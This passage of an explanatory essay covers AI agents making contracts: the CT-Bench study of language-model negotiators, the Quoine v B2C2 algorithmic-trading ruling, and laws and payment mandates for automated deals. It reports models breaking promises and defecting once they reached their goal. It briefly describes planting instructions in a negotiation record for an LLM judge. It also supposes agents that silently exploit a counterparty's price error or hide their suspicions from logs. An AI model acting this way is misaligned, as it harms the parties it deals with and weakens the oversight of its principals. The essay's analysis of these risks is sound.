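In the main version, players promise to pay for a number of each other's later moves instead of swapping chips. When the time comes, the player who made the promise decides whether to keep it. The prompt described every model as "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score". Each model played against a copy of itself.

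### Three kinds of contract

Before the first move, the players could also negotiate a binding contract, for up to eight turns. Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds.

With a compiled contract, the players agree on which squares each will pay for. Another language model, Qwen3 235B, turns their agreement into a structured list of squares, payers and colours, which both players must approve. When a player moves onto a listed square, a program takes the chip from the other player. If the other player has no such chip left, it scores zero for the whole game.

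With a natural-language contract, the players negotiate about the same thing, but nobody writes a list. At each move, Qwen3 235B, acting as a judge, rereads the whole conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If it does, the chip is transferred.

In a points contract, each player promises that if it reaches the goal, it will give the other between 0 and 20 points, and a program transfers the points at the end. This is similar to Haupt and colleagues' reward transfers. The contract doesn't require either player to pay for the other's moves, but it can give them a reason to.

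### Less trust needed, more games finished

Without a contract, the models broke 32 percent of their promises on average. The table shows how much this varied and how the joint reward changed with a compiled contract.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract (%) | Joint reward without a contract | Joint reward with a compiled contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
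| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 94 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Compiled contracts raised the average joint reward across the models from 0.77 to 0.89. Nearly all of the increase came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. Haiku and Maverick already did well without a contract, so they had little to gain. Scout broke half its promises but still did fairly well, and it gained nothing from the contract.

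Most of the benefit seems to come from commitment. Wyse and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which players swapped chips on the spot, so nobody had to rely on a promise. In that version, compiled contracts raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. Contracts are useful mainly when one side has to perform before the other, as with the buyer who pays in advance.

The delay matters most to whichever side has to rely on the other last. On some mutually dependent boards, the two squares next to the goal have the same colour, so one player controls the other's access to the goal. By then, the controlling player may no longer need its partner, like a customer in Sajja and Zimmermann's ContractSim who has received all the food but still owes a payment. Without a contract, these controlling players broke 30 percent of their promises to pay for such a square. Points contracts reduced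 this to 21 percent, because a player that stood to receive points had a reason to let its partner finish.

### Why plain language did worse

On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 79 percent of games with compiled contracts, 61 percent with no contract, and 46 percent with natural-language contracts. A binding natural-language contract thus seems to have been worse than no contract on these boards.

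The terms were about equally good under both kinds of contract, with players covering about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 each. Each player needed two chips, so they usually had to arrange a little more help during the game, and the natural-language contracts failed at this stage. Players with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game and accepted 0.7, while those with compiled contracts proposed 3 and accepted 1.4. When models declined to trade, they cited their existing contract as a reason 94 percent of the time with natural-language contracts and 74 percent with compiled ones.

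Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement. A plausible reason is that missing squares are easy to spot in a short list, whereas a long, friendly conversation can leave the impression that everything has been settled. People can also leave a meeting thinking they agreed on more than they did.

The judge may also have contributed to the poor results under natural-language contracts. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that it had approved and found only three errors, in which it had confused the square with a nearby one. They checked only approved moves, so they did not measure how often the judge refused a move that the contract covered. Such refusals were probably not the main problem. In the version with immediate swaps, players made about as many moves under natural-language contracts as under compiled ones, but still did badly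 with the natural-language contracts.

The damage was limited to boards where both players needed help. Over all 80 boards, both players finished in 57 percent of games with natural-language contracts and 60 percent of games without a contract, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What bargaining power did to the terms

On the asymmetric boards, compiled contracts mostly helped Blue, the weaker player. Blue's average reward was 68 percent higher than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. Red could finish alone, so it could have demanded much more than it gave. But in 49 percent of these contracts, both players covered the same number of squares. The people who traded chips in the experiment by Qian and colleagues also tended to ask for as many chips as they offered.

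This may be a norm of equality, or Red may have failed to see how it could profit. Suppose Red can take a six-move route over its own colour and score 70 alone, while Blue needs Red to spend a chip on one of Blue's moves. If Red instead took another six-move route that crosses two blue squares, Blue could spend its chips on those two moves in return. Red would spend four chips on its own moves and one on Blue's, leaving it with 11 chips and a score of 75. Blue would score 65 instead of nothing. To find this deal, Red has to think about the contract and a new route at the same time, and Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models often couldn't. On these boards, both players beat the scores they could reach alone in 6 percent of games with compiled contracts, and in none without a contract.

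Points are easier to bargain over because neither side has to plan a route. On asymmetric boards, 39 percent of the points contracts promised points to only one player, and for the Qwen models the share was 74 percent. In one negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents, Red opened by demanding all 20 of Blue's finishing points for its help and offering none of its own. Blue offered 5, then 15, then agreed to give 18.

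These terms are less harsh than they sound, because the only side that has to hand over points can still keep most of the surplus. Suppose again that both players have a six-move route and that Blue needs help with one move. Without a deal, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If Red pays for the move, Red has 65 points and Blue has 75. Blue then hands over the 18 points, which leaves Red with 83 and Blue with 57. Red has gained 13 from the deal and Blue 57. Nash's rule would split the total gain of 70 equally, so Blue would have to hand over 40 points, twice the maximum that the game allows.

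Red's success came partly from knowing how much Blue needed it. When GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's chips and routes, the contract promised Red 12.9 more points on average than it promised Blue. When they couldn't, the difference was 5.1. Take-it-or-leave-it offers also went well for Red on the asymmetric boards. But Red always spoke first, and it secured about 60 percent of the promised points even on boards where the players' positions were equal. Some of the apparent reward for a stronger position may therefore come from making the first offer, which is also an advantage in Rubinstein's model.

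A good contract also did not guarantee a good result. GPT-4.1 agents signed a points contract in every game, but on the asymmetric boards they never both scored more than they could have alone. Red would lose 5 points for each move it helped Blue make, so a promise of 18 points should have been reason enough to help with one or two, but the agents did not act on the incentives they had agreed to.

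### Against a partner who cheats

Copies of the same model tend to share habits, so Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models on the mutually dependent boards. They paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku, which kept all 81 of its promises, and with Qwen3 30B, which kept only 6 of 133. The table shows GPT-4.1's average score.

| GPT-4.1's partner | GPT-4.1's colour | No contract | Compiled contract |
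|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Red | 69.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Blue | 70.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Red | 0.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Blue | 3.2 | 48.5 |

The contract helped a great deal against Qwen but left GPT-4.1 about 10 points worse off with Haiku. An agent that knows its partner is reliable may therefore do better without a formal contract, as some of Macaulay's businessmen believed. However, an agent meeting a stranger doesn't know whether its partner is reliable.

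Qwen also gained from the contract. When it played Red without one, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, reached the goal and then stopped cooperating, earning 51.5 points on average. A compiled contract prevented this, and Qwen earned 65.2. When it played Blue without a contract, it turned down GPT-4.1's offers and earned only 8 points, compared with 47.2 under the contract.

Wyse and colleagues tested only six models, all from 2025, and newer ones may plan better routes and contracts. Apart from the cross-model games, every model played only against itself, and most played each board once with each kind of contract. When the researchers repeated the games five times with GPT-4.1, the ranking of the contracts stayed the same. But the share of games that both players finished varied by 10 percentage points with natural-language contracts, compared with about 3 or less for the two kinds that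 a program enforced. The poor results for natural-language contracts are therefore less certain than the good results for compiled ones. The players also met only once, so they had no reputation to protect, which probably makes automatic enforcement look more valuable than it would be between regular partners.

### What a program can and cannot enforce

Compiled contracts suit CT-Bench unusually well because the board never changes, a move either happens or doesn't, and the program has access to all the information. Wyse and colleagues expect such contracts to do worse in volatile settings, where the parties can't foresee every outcome.

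Suppose the seller in the delivery example deposits 60, and a program gives the deposit to the buyer if the goods have not arrived by Friday. This stops a seller from keeping the buyer's money and delivering nothing. But an honest seller whose van breaks down before 3 percent of deliveries will lose an average of 1.80 per order, even if Saturday would have suited the buyer just as well. If the seller's cost rises to 120, it will deliver at a loss of 40 rather than forfeit 60, even though the goods are worth only 100 to the buyer. A person who had agreed to the same terms could phone the buyer, who might waive the deposit, but the program can accept a waiver only if it has an instruction that allows one.

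The parties can write some of this flexibility into the code. They can set an exit penalty of 20, allow an extra day, or let the program cancel the contract whenever both sides sign a release. The first two options require the parties to anticipate the problem. The release doesn't, but it requires the other side's consent when one side may be desperate. Simple rules can also be blunt. Under CT-Bench's penalty, a player that can't supply a promised chip loses all its points, whether it spent the chip on purpose or miscounted.

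The program also enforces mistakes in the terms. In one negotiation on a mutually dependent board, a GPT-4.1 agent playing Red offered Blue a red chip to enter a blue square. Its next proposal left out a square that Blue could not enter with its own chips. Blue noticed both errors, but if it had signed either version, exact enforcement would have left it unable to reach the goal. Blue also falsely claimed that it could reach the goal alone, and Red added a green chip to its offer. The final contract bound Red to give that chip too.

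Outside a game, somebody also has to report what happened to the program. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes that a third party trusted by both sides should run the enforcement software. The software holds the client's payment until the agent doing the work proves that it has finished, then releases it without further approval from the client, so the client can't withhold money it owes. Because the software checks a proof before each action, even a malicious agent can't collect money it hasn't earned, and nobody has to understand the agent's reasoning.

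Automatic enforcement suits payments, bookings and access to documents. These recur so often that the parties can reuse a tested contract, which saves much of the work of putting their intentions into formal terms. Deliveries of goods are harder because a courier's scan may prove when a box arrived, but not that the seller packed it carefully or that it contains what the buyer ordered. A program that pays on the scan lets a dishonest seller send an empty box, while one that waits for the buyer's confirmation lets a dishonest buyer block payment by refusing to confirm.

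A language model acting as judge could look at photographs, hear both sides and excuse a failure to deliver caused by a hurricane. This would restore some of the discretion that automatic enforcement removes, but it would also create new ways to cheat. The judge in CT-Bench reads everything the parties wrote during their negotiation, so an agent could try to plant an instruction there for the judge to follow later. For large trades, it seems safer to let a program handle the parts it can observe, such as holding the money, and to give the judge only what is still in dispute, with a person able to review its decision before the program pays out. After that, a party that signed mistaken terms can get its money back only if the other side agrees or a court orders it.

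## Quoine v B2C2: a court judges a trade between two programs

A court can ask why a deal went wrong and undo it, which a program that enforces a contract usually can't do. In 2020, Singapore's highest court had to decide whether to undo trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The judges disagreed about whose knowledge matters when no human knows that a contract is being made.

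### Thirteen trades in one night

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine also did about 98 percent of the exchange's market-making, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its software took prices for these offers from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the software, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The software's error alerts were off, so it gave no warning.

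Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining offers. Two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange constantly estimated from the available offers what it would cost them to buy the ether back. With so few offers left, the exchange flagged them on 19 April as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

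That price came from B2C2, a trading firm registered in England and Wales. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running if it found too few offers. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12. Pulsar alone sold about 3,000 bitcoin, although it owned only about 13.5, because the exchange did not check its balance.

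At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms made a filled order "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this statement was not part of the contract.

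In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Judge Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court found Quoine liable for breach of contract and breach of trust. He did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much that this would have caused it substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages for a later stage. In February 2020, the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on breach of contract by four votes to one. It reversed the ruling on breach of trust because Quoine owed customers their balances, much as a bank does, and did not hold particular coins for them.

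### When only one side is mistaken

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party from a contract if it made a mistake and the other side knew or should have known. Suppose the seller in the delivery example means to ask for 80 but writes 8. A buyer who knows that the seller meant 80 cannot hold the seller to 8, but a buyer who reasonably takes it for a special offer can, since nobody could rely on a contract if the other side could escape by revealing a private error.

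Singapore law has two versions of the doctrine. Under the common law, the mistake must concern a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side must have actually known about it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. If both conditions hold, there was never a contract. The second version comes from equity, rules that judges developed to soften the strict law. Under this version, the other side need only have had reason to know about the mistake, but it must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then valid until the mistaken party has it set aside.

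At common law, a mistake about the circumstances of a deal is not enough to escape it. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. Even if the farmer knew this, he could hold the trainer to the deal unless he also knew that the trainer thought the contract promised old oats. By the same logic, a buyer whose agent agrees to pay 95 because it has misjudged the market must usually pay, even if the seller notices the mistake.

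### The programmer's knowledge

The majority found no mistake about the price, because both programs had done what their programmers wrote them to do. The customers' mistake was about the circumstances, since they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. That finding was enough to defeat the common-law defence, but the majority also considered what B2C2 had known.

Quoine wanted the court to ask what the parties would have agreed if they had met on a trading floor that night. The majority called this "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. B2C2's software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the majority looked at Boonen, who had decided what it would do. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would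 accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that.

Thorley had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software. The law firm WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the Court of Appeal extended this period to when the contract was made. Otherwise, a programmer could discover a fault on the exchange, leave the program running and keep the profit. There was no evidence that Boonen had done this. He had lowered the fallback price first to 50 and then to 10, and had chosen it mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The courts considered this opportunistic but not sinister.

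This result has some claim to fairness, because Quoine's own errors caused the trades and B2C2 had no part in them. The majority compared the case to that of a buyer who accepts a bad price because a third party has lied to him. His contract with an innocent seller still stands. But the test also favours programmers who give little thought to who might accept an extreme price. Asking what a programmer should have known reduces this problem, but only for mistakes he could have foreseen.

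### What any trader would have seen

Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that there had been no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades under equity. He objected that the majority's test ignored the state of the market when the programs traded. To fail that test, Boonen would have had to foresee that night's breakdown, or believe that nobody could ever accept his price except by mistake.

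Mance asked instead whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have seen the trades as anything but the result of a major error. B2C2's email the next morning made it obvious that none could. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He thought that merely keeping a benefit you immediately recognise as an error can be unconscionable. He accepted that Quoine had been careless but did not think this justified giving B2C2 a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. The same trades could have happened without any carelessness, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

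Reversing trades can also cause harm. B2C2's software had already sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine took it back, so B2C2 may have had to replace about 1,000 coins. Mance would let a court refuse to cancel a trade if cancelling it would hurt innocent third parties, but nobody had raised that objection. A trader might also claim that a deal was a mistake just because the market later moved against them. Mance's test guards against this by requiring an obvious error. That requirement is easy to apply when the price is 250 times the market price, but much harder when it is 10 percent above it.

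### Agents that can spot a mistake

An agent built on a language model can question why anyone would pay 10 bitcoin for an ether, which Boonen's program could not do. Suppose the seller's agent quotes a price of 8 instead of 80. The buyer's agent notes in its private reasoning that this must be a mistake, and accepts before the seller can correct it. Nobody at the buyer's firm sees any of this until the next day.

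The majority's test works badly here. The company that trained the model knew nothing about the delivery, and the buyer may only have told its agent to get a low price. If only their knowledge counts, the buyer can keep goods that cost 60 to supply after paying 8, even though its own agent recognised the mistake. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose mental state matters when a non-deterministic AI system makes a contract without human involvement. The majority based its reasoning on deterministic programs, so a later court could answer this question differently. Thorley also expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

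A court could treat what the agent worked out as something its principal knew, as the law often does with a human employee. It would then need evidence of the agent's reasoning. Logs would help, but as Araujo and Uhlig warn, a model's explanation does not reliably reveal how it reached its answer. The rule would also give companies a reason to delete logs, or to train agents not to write down their suspicions. Courts could treat either as deliberately ignoring the obvious, but only if they could find out why the records were missing.

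Mance's test avoids this problem because any reasonable trader would see that 8 was a slip, whatever the buyer's agent wrote. The test is less helpful if the seller's agent meant 80 but offered 62, since a seller with too much stock might accept that price. The reasoning recorded by the buyer's agent may then be the only evidence that the buyer's side knew 62 was a mistake. A sensible rule for AI agents would therefore cancel deals that any trader would recognise as errors and use the agent's records in less obvious cases.

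### Binding deals and unexpected actions

Before a court can consider mistake, it needs to know whether two programs can make a contract. In the United States, they can under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the version in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" their actions or the resulting terms.

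The Act's rules on errors are narrower. One, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, covers parties that have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in transmission. Suppose a seller's message of 80 arrives as 8. If the seller followed the procedure and the buyer skipped a check that would have caught the error, the seller can avoid the effect of the garbled message. Another rule, in the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, helps a person who makes an error while dealing with a program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10. The person must not have had a chance to correct the error and must report it promptly. Neither rule covers a seller's agent that chooses the wrong price by itself, so that case still falls under the ordinary law of mistake.

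The United Nations commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Like the American Act, it prevents a party from challenging a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, whatever an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide describes such systems as tools without a will of their own.

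A party also cannot excuse a breach by blaming its software. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, deals with unexpected actions. It prevents a party from relying on what the other side's system did if two conditions hold:

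- The other side could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The party relying on the action knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it.

A buyer that accepted a price of 8 knowing it was a slip probably could not enforce the deal. In the Toronto keyboard sale, Robb may not have expected Muse to arrange a visit. But Usman thought he was writing to Robb and had no reason to suspect anything, so under article 8 he could still rely on what Muse had agreed.

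However, Article 8 would not clearly settle *Quoine*. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but it is less clear what B2C2 should have known. According to the guide, the test is what a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. B2C2 loses, as Mance wanted, if that person is awake and watching the market, but it may win if the person is asleep while the software runs, as B2C2's staff presumably were. The drafters considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind when a system acts for it, but left the matter to judges.

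### Who bears the risk of a strange result

A consumer may be less able than a company to understand or control an agent. In April 2025, the European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers and scholars, adopted model rules for consumers' "digital assistants" (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), the rules require an assistant's supplier to let the consumer confirm a contract or object to it. They also limit the consumer's responsibility if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that this could be unfair to traders. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, thought some of the rules might be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

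Companies can put such rules in their contracts without waiting for new laws. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this, written with UNCITRAL. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, the institute has not yet approved the terms, and the project runs until March 2027. The draft offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome: an action outside the limits set in the contract, an action the parties could not reasonably have expected, or a departure from the settings the user chose.

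The draft also has four options for what happens next. Under one, the unexpected outcome automatically does not bind the user. Under another, the user can object, and the two sides then decide together whether to release the user. The other two let the user either keep the deal or get out of it by giving prompt notice.

That choice can be unfair to the other side. Suppose a buyer's agent should have agreed on 80 but malfunctions, and is equally likely to end up at 70 or 90. A buyer that can choose will keep a deal at 70 and cancel one at 90, so the seller bears the losses from malfunctions without ever getting the gains. Letting either side cancel after a malfunction would be fairer. Defining errors by the user's own settings creates another problem. The seller can't see those settings, so a buyer who regrets paying 90 could later claim to have set a limit of 85.

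### Signed mandates and their limits

A signed record of the agent's instructions, made before the deal, makes that lie harder to tell. In its Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, Google calls such records mandates. In the protocol's first version, a buyer who would not be present for the purchase signed an intent mandate with conditions such as what to buy and the highest price. A buyer who was present signed a cart mandate for the exact goods and price. A separate payment mandate showed the bank and the card network that an agent was involved. The signatures are cryptographic, so anyone with the right key can check whether someone has altered the record.

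Other systems limit the payment itself. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe also introduced in September 2025, an agent can receive a payment token that works only with one seller, up to a set amount and until a set date. Even if another program tricks the agent, it can't use the token to spend more than the set amount.

Limits like these would have prevented most of the damage at Quoine. The exchange bought ether at the best available price, however high. A maximum of, say, 0.08 bitcoin per ether would have blocked every trade with B2C2. Checking Pulsar's balance would have stopped it from selling 3,000 bitcoin when it had 13.5. But a limit that is too strict blocks good deals. Even with these limits, the two customers' loans would have remained open until someone found the fault.

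If something still goes wrong, a buyer who paid by card can usually dispute the payment through its bank. The table shows roughly how these protections work together for a buyer who has authorised its agent to spend up to 100.

| What goes wrong | Mandate or spending limit | Refund or card dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay 120 | Blocks the payment or proves that it was unauthorised | Usually available if the payment went through |
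| The agent pays 100 but could have paid 80 | No help | Usually unavailable |
| The seller delivers nothing | Proves what the buyer ordered | Usually available |
| Careless handling causes damage that appears months later | No help | Often too late, and hard to prove |
| The buyer falsely claims that nothing arrived | Proves the order but not the delivery | May wrongly favour the buyer |

A mandate proves what the principal authorised, but not that the agent used its authority well or that the seller performed. An instruction such as "Buy a good keyboard for up to 100" is still vague after the principal signs it. Mandates designed for shopping also do little to protect a seller whose agent accepts too low a price, unless the seller has signed a minimum. Card disputes depend on a bank that can reverse the payment. Cryptocurrency payments are usually final, so a buyer who pays that way may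 have to rely on the seller to refund them voluntarily.

### Deals beyond the reach of a court

B2C2 and Quoine spent years in court over 3,093 bitcoin. Small losses, like those on the pea contract, are rarely worth a lawsuit. Buyers can sometimes combine their claims, but first they have to discover that the same seller cheated all of them.

This is worse when the buyer and seller are in different countries. A buyer may have to find out which country's law applies, sue there, and then persuade a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment. The Model Law could make the rules more alike, but only among countries that enact it, and it doesn't make a small claim cheaper to pursue.

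The Model Law assigns an agent's acts to the person who uses it, but a buyer who can't find that person has nobody to sue. Trading on Quoine's exchange was anonymous, but every customer had an identification number, so the parties could be identified after a trade. An agent with no known principal and no such record can take a payment and disappear. Until there is something like the registration that Hadfield and Koh discuss, a careful agent should pay such a partner only after delivery, or in small instalments.

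In these cases, much depends on how agents behave when nobody can force them. A simple norm for obvious mistakes would be to ask before accepting. If a buyer's agent is offered a delivery for 8, it can ask whether the seller meant 80. Asking takes a second and does no harm if the offer was genuine. If the agent notices the mistake only after accepting, it should offer to cancel the deal or pay the intended price.

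This norm can also serve the principal's interests. If a seller mistakenly quotes a price of 8 instead of 80, the buyer gains 72 at the seller's expense. When everyone keeps such windfalls, a firm that buys as often as it sells and makes as many mistakes as its partners gains nothing on average, and it has to pay for extra checks to protect itself. A firm whose agents rarely make mistakes would profit from keeping the windfalls, at least until its partners noticed. Such a firm has less to gain from the norm, so it may have to tell its agents explicitly to point out the other side's errors.
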